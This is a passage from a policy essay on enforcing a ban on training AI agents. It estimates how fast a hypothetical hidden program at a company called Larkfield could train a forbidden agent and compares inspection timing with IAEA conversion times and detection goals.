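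Automated research is the most serious challenge to the estimate of a decade. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use and was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. If a hidden program got the same benefit, each year of detection lag would allow about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

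There are reasons to doubt that it could. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must trust METR's judgment. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. People also remain central to the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing code for the systems that serve its models.

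Automated research also uses a lot of computing, which a hidden program is short of. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. At the earlier assumption of $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 50 H100s running around the clock. Twenty researchers at Larkfield would then need 1,000 of the 1,400 hidden chips for their AI assistants, leaving 400 for training. They would probably need fewer than 1,000, because OpenAI's prices include a profit. Larkfield could buy the assistance from another company, if a ban left any on sale, but the purchases would leave invoices.

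### A deadline for inspectors

The IAEA plans its inspections around how quickly a state could misuse its nuclear material. For each type of material it estimates a "conversion time", how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for natural or low-enriched uranium. The agency then sets "timeliness goals" for detecting a diversion, which are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for the rest. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal, so even the IAEA accepts that it might detect a diversion too late in the worst case.

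An equivalent for agents would be the time a violator needs to finish the remaining work, given what it already has. The table uses the earlier figures of 12 million chip-hours for RL and 2.8 million for pretraining, and leaves out experiments and failures.

| What the violator already has | Remaining work | Shortest time to a working agent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent trained before the ban | Copy the weights to other computers | Hours |
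| An open model, tasks and 20,000 chips | RL | About 25 days |
| An open model, tasks and 1,400 chips | RL | About a year |
| Training data, tasks and 1,400 chips | Pretraining, then RL | About 15 months |

The 25-day estimate assumes that Larkfield switched all its declared chips to the forbidden work and divided it perfectly among them. In practice the work would take longer, because RL runs in rounds that each start from the result of the last. Even so, quarterly accounts would be too slow for a company of Larkfield's size. Inspectors would need monthly checks, or sensors that report continuously. For a program of 1,400 chips, checks every few months would be frequent enough, provided that inspectors could detect the program at all.

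No inspection schedule would work for an agent trained before the ban. The IAEA can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors could account for every declared copy of an old agent and still not know about another one. They would have to check what the chips are running instead.

The nuclear goals also apply to material that a state has declared, and the secret plants that have been discovered took years to find. Conversion times for agents would also shrink. If better methods halved the required chip-hours every year, a program that takes Larkfield a year today would take six months next year, and a timetable written into a treaty would soon be out of date.

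Late detection would still be useful. A finished bomb can deter enemies from a bunker, but an agent does nothing unless it is running on chips, and it needs more chips to do more work. If inspectors found Larkfield's agent six months after its training ended, they could still shut down the 1,400 chips before it spread to the other 18,600. Larkfield might keep a copy of the weights, so inspectors would have to keep watching its computers.
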